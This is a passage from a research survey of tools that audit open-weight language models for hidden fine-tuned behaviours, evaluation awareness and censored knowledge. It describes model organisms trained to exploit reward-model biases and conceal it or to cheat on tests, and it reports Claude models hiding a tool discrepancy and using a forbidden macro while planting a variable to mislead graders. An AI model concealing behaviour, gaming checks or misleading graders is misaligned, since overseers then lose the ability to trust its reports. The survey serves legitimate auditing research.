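UAV trains its decoder for this purpose. In an experiment posted on a forum, an independent researcher instead used two of Anthropic's released NLAs without further training. The researcher took 45 SAE directions from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, covering themes such as war, music and cooking, and mapped them into layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B with a linear map fitted on Wikipedia sentences. Gemma's activation verbalizer (AV) then described the mapped directions, and Qwen's own AV described the originals for comparison.

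NLA explanations all have a similar format, so any two of them look somewhat alike. The researcher therefore subtracted a baseline:

lift = similarity to Qwen's description of the same feature − average similarity to Qwen's descriptions of the other features

If Gemma's description of a cooking feature has a similarity of 0.7 to Qwen's description of that feature and an average similarity of 0.5 to Qwen's descriptions of other features, the lift is 0.2. The average lift was 0.163, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.118 to 0.207. When the researcher mixed each mapped direction with an average Gemma activation to make it more like the AV's usual input, the average lift was 0.209 (0.161 to 0.257). The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether mixing helps.

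The post's summary describes the control as explanations of random directions, but the formula uses the other 44 features. Those features are the more useful control because real features also produce coherent descriptions. The result shows that the map preserved some of each feature's meaning.

A positive lift doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate. It requires only that a description be closer to the right feature than to the average of the others, which is easy when the themes are as different as war and cooking. In one case, a feature for food and recipes was described as a feature for preparing mushrooms. The similarity scores came from a small text-embedding model and measured agreement with Qwen's AV, which also makes mistakes. The experiment covered only one pair of models and 45 features, and both layers were about 70% of the way through their models. The researcher had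 also tried one or two features from Llama-3.1-8B, too few to say whether the method works there.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of feature labelling, limited to the Gemma 3 family. It trained Gemma-3-27B to label its own SAE features, then connected the 1B and 4B models to it with a linear adapter. The 27B model labelled the 1B model's features better than a verbalizer made from the 1B model did, but it did not label the 4B model's features better than a verbalizer made from the 4B model.

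### Knowledge supplied by the decoder

A decoder that stores more facts than the donor can produce answers that the donor's activation does not contain. Suppose a small donor processes a sentence about an obscure footballer, and the adapter conveys only the name. A large decoder may add the player's country, even if the donor does not store that fact. The score would rise, but the country in the explanation would have come from the decoder. This could account for some of the improvement with larger decoders, although larger models may also be better at interpreting soft tokens.

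One of UAV's mistakes may have come from the decoder's memory. In the text, Senator Strom Thurmond had won the Democratic primary in South Carolina in 1960. Asked for the person's political affiliation, UAV answered "Republican". Thurmond joined the Republicans in 1964, so the decoder may have identified him and recalled his later party. It may also have guessed between the two main parties.

The ablations address only part of this objection. They show that the decoder could not answer most fact questions from the question alone, but the footballer example would pass the same test because its answer depends on the activation. Separating the two sources requires facts that only one of the models knows, as in the PersonaQA experiments with invented people. The UAV team did not run such a test across models.

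Another control keeps the text and the explainer the same and changes only the donor. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* did this with Taboo models. It gave identical prompts to three versions of one base model, each hiding a different word, and used the same AV to read their activations. The AV named another version's word at no more than 2.8% of positions, far less often than the correct one. Neither the text nor the AV's own knowledge can explain that difference. However, the AV came from the same base model as the donors, and none of these studies ran the test with an explainer from another family.

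In the forum experiment, the comparison with other features shows that Gemma's AV wasn't just describing its usual themes every time. The comparison can't show where an added detail came from, so the mushrooms could be an error in the map or something the AV added.

UAV's questions are also only about the text the donor read, and the alignment stage trains the adapter to recover that text. A foreign decoder could therefore score well just by recovering this text from the donor's activations, so good scores don't show that it can report what the donor has inferred or is hiding.

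### What sharing saves, and which errors it spreads

Sharing a decoder saves computing time when the donor is large. For a 12-billion-parameter donor, replacing a decoder of the same size with Qwen3-4B cut one pass through the alignment data from 7.1 to 2.7 GPU-hours, and one pass through the questions from 26.5 to 11.6. The validation loss rose slightly, from 1.60 to 1.66. The saving matters less for small activation oracles, which already take little compute to train, and should matter more for NLAs, which require reinforcement learning.

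Connecting five models directly to one another, in both directions, would require 5 × 4 = 20 maps. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) needs only five pairs of maps, because it gives each model one encoder into a shared space and one decoder out of it. Adding a model requires training one new pair on unlabelled text, and 10,000 text positions are almost enough. Tools built in the shared space then work on every connected model, and one model's activations can pass through the space to an NLA made for another. On nine properties such as refusal and sentiment, a single set of shared probes had an average AUC of 0.966 on the four original models, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each. The shared probes had an average AUC of 0.959 on a fifth model added later.

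These results apply only to models that passed a compatibility test. For each candidate, the researchers fitted a linear map from its activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B and checked whether the map could match activations from the same text. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the rejected ones scored 5% or less. The five in the main study include a Llama and a Qwen but no Gemma, so a shared explainer may not be available for every family.

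A shared explainer also repeats its mistakes across the models it reads. If a Qwen decoder avoids a politically sensitive topic, it may leave that topic out of its descriptions of Llama and Gemma. An auditor who got the same description for all three models might take the agreement as confirmation, even though one decoder produced all three. Explainers built separately for each model would give more independent evidence, though not fully independent if they learned from the same summaries or questions.

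The adapter can also hide differences between models. Kim and colleagues train a new model's encoder partly to match the average of the models already connected. They also train the encoder and decoder to preserve the new model's own activations. However, an NLA made for Qwen can describe only what the translation into Qwen's coordinates preserves. Something that only the new model represents, such as a secret it was trained to keep, may have no counterpart there. The explainer could then fluently describe what the models share and miss what the auditor was looking for.

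## Finding what fine-tuning changed in an open model

Auditors often want to know what further training added to a model, including anything its developer did not mention. To learn which tools can reveal this, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The Taboo models are a simple example. Other organisms flatter their users, favour one country's interests or give dangerous medical advice. Since the researchers know the behaviour, they can count how often an auditor finds it.

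### The audit of a Claude model organism

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* introduced a model with a hidden motive, which is to do whatever it believes will score well with reward models. Three of four human teams discovered the motive without knowing how the model had learned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the same task, with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. The variant's pretraining text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Later training taught the variant to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

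The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the earlier game. It could always talk to the target, and in some runs it could also use an NLA or an SAE, or search the target's training data. To win, the auditor had to show in its final report that the target knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just list odd behaviours.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
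|---|---|---|
| None | won 12–15% of runs, against under 3% without it | no reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | no gain, because searching alone worked well | no reliable gain |
| Pretraining and later training data | more wins | no reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary. Agents did better with the pretraining text alone than with all the data. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later training data because they expected misbehaviour to come from it. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

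In a typical success without training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped agents see what the biases had in common, but it did not help them find significantly more individual biases.

The SAE failed because it was trained on ordinary text without the Oxford documents, and an SAE tends to learn features only for things that appear often in its training text. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The NLA was also trained on text without those documents, but it had inherited the target's knowledge of the study. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes earlier agents that solved the game 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs. Those agents could succeed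 with an SAE whose training text included the Oxford documents, but not with one trained on other text. Their success rates are not directly comparable with the new ones because the auditor model and its software were different.

The result also depended on the layer. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and the four released open NLAs all read layers about two thirds of the way through. An auditor without this prior knowledge would probably achieve less than the 12–15%.

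### Subtracting the original model

Someone auditing a fine-tuned open model can often download the original too and run both on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this comparison into a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It requires no training and no access to the fine-tuning data:

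1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of random web text and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the passages.
3. Use Patchscopes and the logit lens to turn each average difference into a list of words.
4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests, at the greatest strength that keeps the answers coherent.

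The second step computes

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

Suppose the original model's activations on two passages are (4, 0, 1) and (0, 5, 2), and the fine-tuned model's are (4.2, 0.1, 3) and (−0.2, 4.9, 4). The differences are (0.2, 0.1, 2) and (−0.2, −0.1, 2), and their average is (0, 0, 2). Averaging cancels the changes that depend on the passage and leaves the change common to both.

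One organism was a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The words read from its difference vector included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model promoted high-growth stocks instead.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms built on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice, six played Taboo, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and steered answers, could send five prompts to both models, and then described what the fine-tuning was about. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5.

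| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and a grade of 4 required specific details. The paper therefore describes the ADL agent as more than twice as good as the chat-only agent at finding the broad objective and over 30 times better at finding details. The second ratio is large mainly because the chat-only agent almost never found any details. The ADL agent also missed them for most organisms.

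The choice of model mattered little. In a statistical analysis, only Gemma-2-9B stood out, with slightly lower grades. The auditor also does not need the exact parent model. For five false-fact organisms on a Qwen and a Llama model, the agent did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the pretrained base model instead, although the difference then also included everything that chat training changed.

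### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page.

To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ with the original model's. In the toy example, (4.2, 0.1, 3) becomes (4.2, 0.1, 1). If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text. Both happened for Qwen3-1.7B and a small Llama model. Gemma-3-1B also got worse on the fine-tuning documents but did not improve on ordinary text. Replacing its activations along other directions did similar damage, so the test was less informative for Gemma.

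Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama-3.2-1B, which may partly explain why the trace became harder to read.

The 91% success rate is therefore a poor guide to results on models with more varied training. Minder and colleagues found weaker but partly readable traces in models adapted to a broad specialist domain, and little or no trace of ordinary chat training.

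### One test on four natural language autoencoders

NLAs can also describe differences between models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from that of a Taboo organism and gave the result to the original model's activation verbalizer. They used the same organisms as in their reuse test (20 for each of the four released NLAs) and 20 prompts unrelated to Taboo. They sampled four explanations of each difference and counted a success if any named the secret word.

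The NLAs recovered the word for most organisms, but larger models did not always give better results. At the best token position for each model, Qwen2.5-7B beat Gemma-3-12B, and Gemma-3-27B beat Llama-3.3-70B. Llama probably did worse because its NLA had poor accuracy on fine-tuned activations in the reuse test.

The best positions came before the user's message, but they differed by model:

- **Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B:** the chat-template tokens around the system prompt.
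- **Gemma-3-27B:** the template tokens that open the user's turn.
- **Gemma-3-12B:** the word "a" in the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

Part of this variation is unavoidable, because Gemma's template has no system role. Since nothing after a token can affect its activation, these readings are the same whatever the user asks, and an auditor can take them without designing a prompt or generating any text. But they provide only one difference vector per organism and position, so the ranking of the four models is based on 20 organisms per model. Positions inside the user's message gave lower success rates, mostly below 30%, though fewer organisms failed completely there.

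Some successes were accidental. On Qwen, the NLA mentioned "book" in 40% of the readings from organisms whose secret word was something else. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the NLA's explanations for a suspect model with those for other fine-tunes of the same original model.

They also compared the NLA with an activation oracle and ADL, using three Qwen2.5-7B organisms fine-tuned on harmful advice. An agent used one method's output to work out what the fine-tuning was about. It could question the models only in the chat-only condition, where it had five prompts. The table gives average grades on a scale of 1 to 5.

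| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods beat chatting, but three organisms on one model are too few to rank the methods. Most of the oracle's lead over the NLA comes from the financial organism, and the NLA did better on medical advice. The NLA's explanations usually began with the format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned finance only in passing, and the agent took the format to be the main finding. The two methods also read different layers of the 28-layer model: the oracle read layer 14 and the NLA read layer 20.

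Further training on activation differences helped Qwen much more than Gemma. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the verbalizer for naming the secret words of six organisms, then tested it on seven others. The share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% on Gemma-3-12B. The Gemma training used a single position before the user's message, where every prompt gives the same activation, so the verbalizer had far less variety to learn from. That choice, rather than the model, may explain the gap.

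### AuditBench and the gap between tools and agents

A model might hide many things besides taboo words and bad advice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 organisms built from Llama-3.3-70B, covering 14 behaviours. One organism subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations on AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

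Four model organisms have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that describe it. Every organism was then trained not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or with KTO, which also penalises confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each organism 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's 10 final guesses was right.

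The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat. The best additions did not read activations at all. In each of them, a helper model wrote many varied prompts:

| Tool added to chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | the organism continues raw text with no chat template | 58.0% |
| User sampling | the organism writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
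| Prefilling | the organism has to continue a reply that the helper has begun | 51.6% |

User sampling exposed the organism that favours Anthropic's researchers. When the organism had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the organism treated people from different companies. None of the activation-based tools helped with this behaviour.

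The activation-based tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and activation oracles. How much they helped depended on how the organism had learned its behaviour. On organisms trained on documents and taught evasion by imitation, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding organisms trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. On those trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and one form of steering worked best, and each did better than plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

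Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigation, by giving their output to a model and asking it to guess the behaviour or to judge whether the output was good evidence. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations:

- **The agent doesn't use the tool enough.** It never called the basic version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.
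- **Noisy output misleads it.** Steering an organism towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.
- **It doesn't recognise what the evidence means.** One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returns the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

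Some of the gap may come from the agent, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow it. But the gap affects how to interpret any tool's standalone score, because a correct explanation among hundreds of vague ones counts as a success in a benchmark but may be useless to an investigator.

AuditBench seems to contradict the results of Minder and colleagues, whose agent did far better with activations than without. Several differences between the studies could explain this. AuditBench's tools read the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the original model's. The chat-only agent that ADL beat did not have the prompting tools that worked best in AuditBench. Half of the conversations used to train AuditBench's organisms were ordinary, which should weaken the traces ADL relies on. Running ADL on these organisms would distinguish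 between these explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues also released Qwen3-14B versions of the organisms, but their main audit results cover only Llama.

### Planted behaviours and ones that arise in ordinary training

Auditors most want to find behaviours that nobody planted. If planted behaviours are easier to read, success on model organisms overstates how well the tools would work on unplanted ones.

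In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They trained OLMo2-1B, whose full training data is public, and Gemma-3-1B to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military conversations. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. The most realistic method altered some of the data in a stage of OLMo's original training instead of adding a separate fine-tuning stage.

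Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens all gave very different results on organisms that behaved alike. The realistic training method often produced the organisms that were hardest to read. Organisms that had learned the behaviour by imitating another organism's answers were generally much harder still. Apart from this, no training method produced organisms that were consistently easy or hard to read across behaviours, tools and the two base models. The organisms are small and their behaviours harmless, but the experiment controls for how strongly each organism shows its behaviour, which AuditBench does not.

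However, realistic organisms are not always harder to read. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities, which can hide the behaviour from some tools. Across 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' study, the logit lens revealed more about models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and chat ability (0.61).

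They found a similar pattern when they retrained 80 Gemma-2-2B organisms that follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. The original training had taught these models to reply with only "yes" or "no". Retraining them with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, restored much of their general ability. The organisms that recovered most also tended to become more readable with the logit lens. Narrow training may therefore leave an unrealistically clear trace for a method such as ADL while making the model harder to read in other ways.

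Anthropic's audits of Claude provide some evidence about behaviours that nobody planted. Besides the unexpected replies in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe giving Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

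In both cases the odd behaviour was visible in the transcript, and the NLA suggested a reason for it. Explaining a visible behaviour is easier than finding one that has not yet appeared. These audits also have no known list of behaviours to check against, so nobody can calculate how many the tools missed.

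## What an outside auditor can establish about a downloaded model

Researchers who build a model organism know what they planted in it and usually have the original model for comparison. An outsider who downloads an unfamiliar model may have only its weights, but can still use the tools described so far to investigate whether the model conceals knowledge and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

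### A worked audit

Suppose a small company publishes the weights of a 27-billion-parameter chat model without explaining how it made the model. The auditor should begin by finding out what the model is based on, because that determines which tools are available. If its configuration file lists 64 layers, a width of 5,120 and a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, it may be a fine-tune of Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.6-27B. Comparing its weights with those of both models should show whether it is based on either, since light fine-tuning changes weights only slightly. If one of them matches, the auditor has the original model and can subtract its activations from those of the company's model.

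A tool built for the original model may not work on the suspect. For example, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Before relying on the original's NLA, the auditor should measure how well it reconstructs the suspect's activations. A good score shows that the NLA can process those activations, but it isn't evidence of how the suspect behaves. If the suspect matches no public model, the auditor has to build every activation-based tool.

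The next step is prompting, which needs no special tools and worked better than activation-based methods in AuditBench. The auditor can let the model continue raw text, write the start of its replies, or fill the prompt with earlier conversations. If the model then produces a statement that it otherwise denies, the auditor can report that the model can produce the statement but usually does not. The auditor needs other evidence to establish whether the statement is true.

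The auditor can then run a Jacobian lens (J-lens) on any odd replies. Neuronpedia has a ready-made one for Qwen3.6-27B, and refitting it to the suspect model takes little compute. According to Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a coding agent can build a lens fairly well from Anthropic's description, although someone should check the result on questions the model can answer.

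Nanda expects the lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. In one of Anthropic's cases, it suggested that Claude had taken a text for a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material that a model reads), which Nanda would not have thought of on a first reading. As a tool for Anthropic's auditing agent, the lens worked moderately better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and about as well as an NLA in some settings, but much worse on language switching and reward hacking. A word in the lens readout is therefore a reason to investigate a concept, but only weak evidence that the concept caused the reply.

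For a fuller description, the auditor can use the NLA that an independent developer trained for Qwen3.6-27B. Most specific claims in NLA explanations of open models lack support in the text, so the auditor should look for themes that recur at many tokens. If a theme recurs for the suspect model but not for the original model on the same text, fine-tuning probably changed how the model represents that subject. To show that the representation affects behaviour, the auditor has to steer or ablate it and check that random directions of the same length have less effect.

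None of these steps can show that a model has no hidden problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger in words, so an NLA could miss a trigger that a probe would detect. A developer could also train a model against the public tools until the tools no longer revealed a problem.

### Checking whether a model recognises tests

A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. The simplest check is to rewrite each test prompt to resemble ordinary use, then compare the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude do the rewriting, which turned one multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. If a model behaves worse on the rewritten prompts, the auditor can conclude that its behaviour depends on how the prompts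 are written, but not yet that it recognised the test, because rewriting changes other things too.

An NLA can reveal a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when its responses don't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and generated an explanation for each token. If a grader model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 explanations, they counted the whole transcript as suspicious. The grader had to ignore explanations that merely described a format, such as a chemistry exam question. Two of the researchers labelled 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

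Under this rule, false alarms become more likely as the auditor reads more tokens. If one explanation in 1,000 mentions testing by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as suspicious when the auditor reads 50 tokens and about 39% when they read 500. The auditor therefore needs a control group of ordinary conversations, read at the same number of tokens. Anthropic used its own coding sessions and real user traffic. An outsider has no such records for the downloaded model but could run it on the user messages in a public collection such as WildChat.

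Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take less compute, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA for two reasons. The question could lead the model to a conclusion it had not reached while answering, and a deceptive model could lie. They note that a linear probe may avoid both problems, and it would take far less compute to run.

To find out whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the auditor can compute a steering direction from two matched prompts, one of which says that the model is being tested. They then subtract this direction from the model's activations while it answers. If the model behaves worse, and subtracting random directions doesn't have the same effect, its good behaviour probably depends partly on recognising tests.

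Reviewing similar experiments with the J-lens, Nanda points out that the intervention may simply stop the model from writing words such as "evaluation", and that whether it has written them can affect what it does next. The auditor could reduce this problem by using only prompts on which the model never mentions testing, with or without steering.

### Suppressed knowledge in Chinese models

Censorship in Chinese models gives auditors a case of hidden knowledge that no researcher planted for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that often refuse to answer or give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

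The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics. They kept 100 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To get the correct answers, they asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times and kept the facts that appeared at least three times and that another model confirmed, more than 1,500 in total. A judge model then counted how many of these facts each answer mentioned or contradicted.

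They tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also processes images. Three methods worked best:

- **Text completion.** The model continued a document, without a chat template, in which a "Chinese AI" had avoided a question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it.
- **Examples in the prompt.** The researchers put 16 of the model's own correct answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive question.
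- **Honesty fine-tuning.** They trained the model to be honest about unrelated subjects. Over ten answers to each question, this raised the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed from 26% to 73%.

None of these methods supplied the censored facts, so the facts must have come from the models. It is less clear that the methods made the models more honest in general, because examples of ordinary chat and fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset also helped. Examples and fine-tuning may both work partly by disrupting the censorship.

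A method that worked in one audit may fail in another. In AuditBench, having the model write the user's message was one of the best ways to find hidden behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues tried a similar technique, and it made both Qwen models less honest than they were without any intervention. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored reply.

Activation-based methods contributed less. Steering towards honesty was not among the most effective ways to get correct answers. An SAE did not clearly help, because most of the features the researchers examined responded only to particular words.

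Probes were more useful for detecting false answers. The researchers trained them on 306 pairs of examples in which the model gave the same statement, once when told to be accurate and once when told to be inaccurate. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the probe was almost as accurate as asking the model to judge its own answer as if another model had written it. On Qwen3-32B, the probe was less accurate than asking the model. Asking the model was nearly as accurate as using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The probe is still useful because it takes less compute to run. It also worked on a subject absent from its training data, which is evidence that the models represent some of their censored answers as false.

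The researchers knew which topics to ask about and could get the facts from an uncensored model. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has neither advantage. The auditor could first use automated methods by Rager and colleagues, cited by Casademunt and colleagues, that discover censored topics without a list.

An auditor should also test each derived model separately. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, gave false answers much less often than R1. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the Llama model, which was uncensored before this training, may have kept its own knowledge and habits.

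Text completion and examples in the prompt also greatly improved the honesty scores of three much larger censored models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. All three began below 30 out of 100, and no method removed every false answer. The researchers did not try steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size.

Government evaluators can download the same weights, but they have not necessarily used them to study activations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 models in September 2025. Its benchmarks for ability, security and censorship all scored the models' outputs. Later government evaluations may have also studied activations.

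### What the tools cost

The computing time needed to build a tool varies widely. The table gives this time as the number of graphics processors (GPUs) multiplied by the hours they ran. The H100 and H200 are Nvidia data-centre chips, and the H200 is newer.

| Tool | Model | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens, four prompts | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | eight H200s for about an hour | about 8 |
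| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | – | about 10 |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | – | about 90 |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | Gemma-3-27B | sixteen H100s for 1.5 days | about 576 |

The NLA took about 70 times as many GPU-hours as the J-lens, for a model with about a fifteenth of the parameters. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, the lens used only four prompts, and the NLA figure leaves out the warm start. But the gap is large enough to matter to an auditor with a small budget.

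Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass per prompt for every entry in an activation. Qwen3.6-27B has a width of 5,120 entries, so ten prompts would take 51,200 backward passes, and Anthropic's 1,000 prompts would take about five million. For a very large model, Nanda expects the main difficulty to be running a backward pass at all when the model doesn't fit on one machine.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Explaining 50 tokens, as in their test for suspicion, produces only about 25,000. An auditor can therefore sample tokens from many transcripts but may miss something that appears at only a few tokens.

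Auditors without hardware can use Anthropic's Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B NLAs on Neuronpedia, where the free limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours.

If the auditor has specific questions, an activation oracle may be a better choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA training was useful preparation for training an oracle for Claude Opus 4.6. It helped, but training the oracle to reproduce nearby text often worked about as well and took fewer resources.

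### Which models have public tools

The next table lists the main public tools for several recent open models, including those that Neuronpedia hosted in mid-October 2026 and others described earlier. Olmo 3 is from the Allen Institute for AI, and gpt-oss-20b is from OpenAI.

| Model | Public tools |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | SAEs |
| Gemma 3 | SAEs, transcoders, NLAs for the 12B and 27B versions |
| Qwen3.6-27B | J-lens, R-lens, template lens, NLA |
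| Qwen3.5 | SAEs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | R-lens |
| Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | SAEs |
| gpt-oss-20b | SAEs |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SAE, NLA, activation oracle |

Many of these tools cover only one layer or one version of a model. Several SAEs on Neuronpedia, for example, cover only a middle layer. The best layer for finding a secret varies from model to model, and an auditor who needs a different layer has to train another tool.

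The table omits the strongest open model, which is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and three weeks earlier Neuronpedia listed no Kimi model. Unless someone has built tools for it since, an auditor would have to rely on prompting and fit their own probes and J-lens. Size alone need not prevent this, since researchers have already fitted a J-lens to Inkling, which has about 950 billion parameters. Building an NLA for a model of that size would take far more work.

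### What outsiders can learn about a closed model

Outsiders who assess a closed model depend on what its developer shares. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would misbehave in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers took no measurements of Claude's activations. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and expect METR's future engagements to have different terms.

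Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during publication. But readers cannot repeat the assessment, because they have neither the internal report nor Claude's weights.

The reviewers had more information in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

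An auditor can examine an open model and publish the results without permission, and others can repeat every measurement. But a developer can give outsiders information that the weights don't contain. For example, an auditor could record every activation in Kimi K3.1 Pro without learning what data Moonshot used or how it monitors the model.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Because outsiders have little access to closed models, many researchers study open ones in the hope that the results will apply to both. One argument for this is that the strongest open models are not far behind the closed ones. Raschka took each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and the strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch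 AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own index and estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

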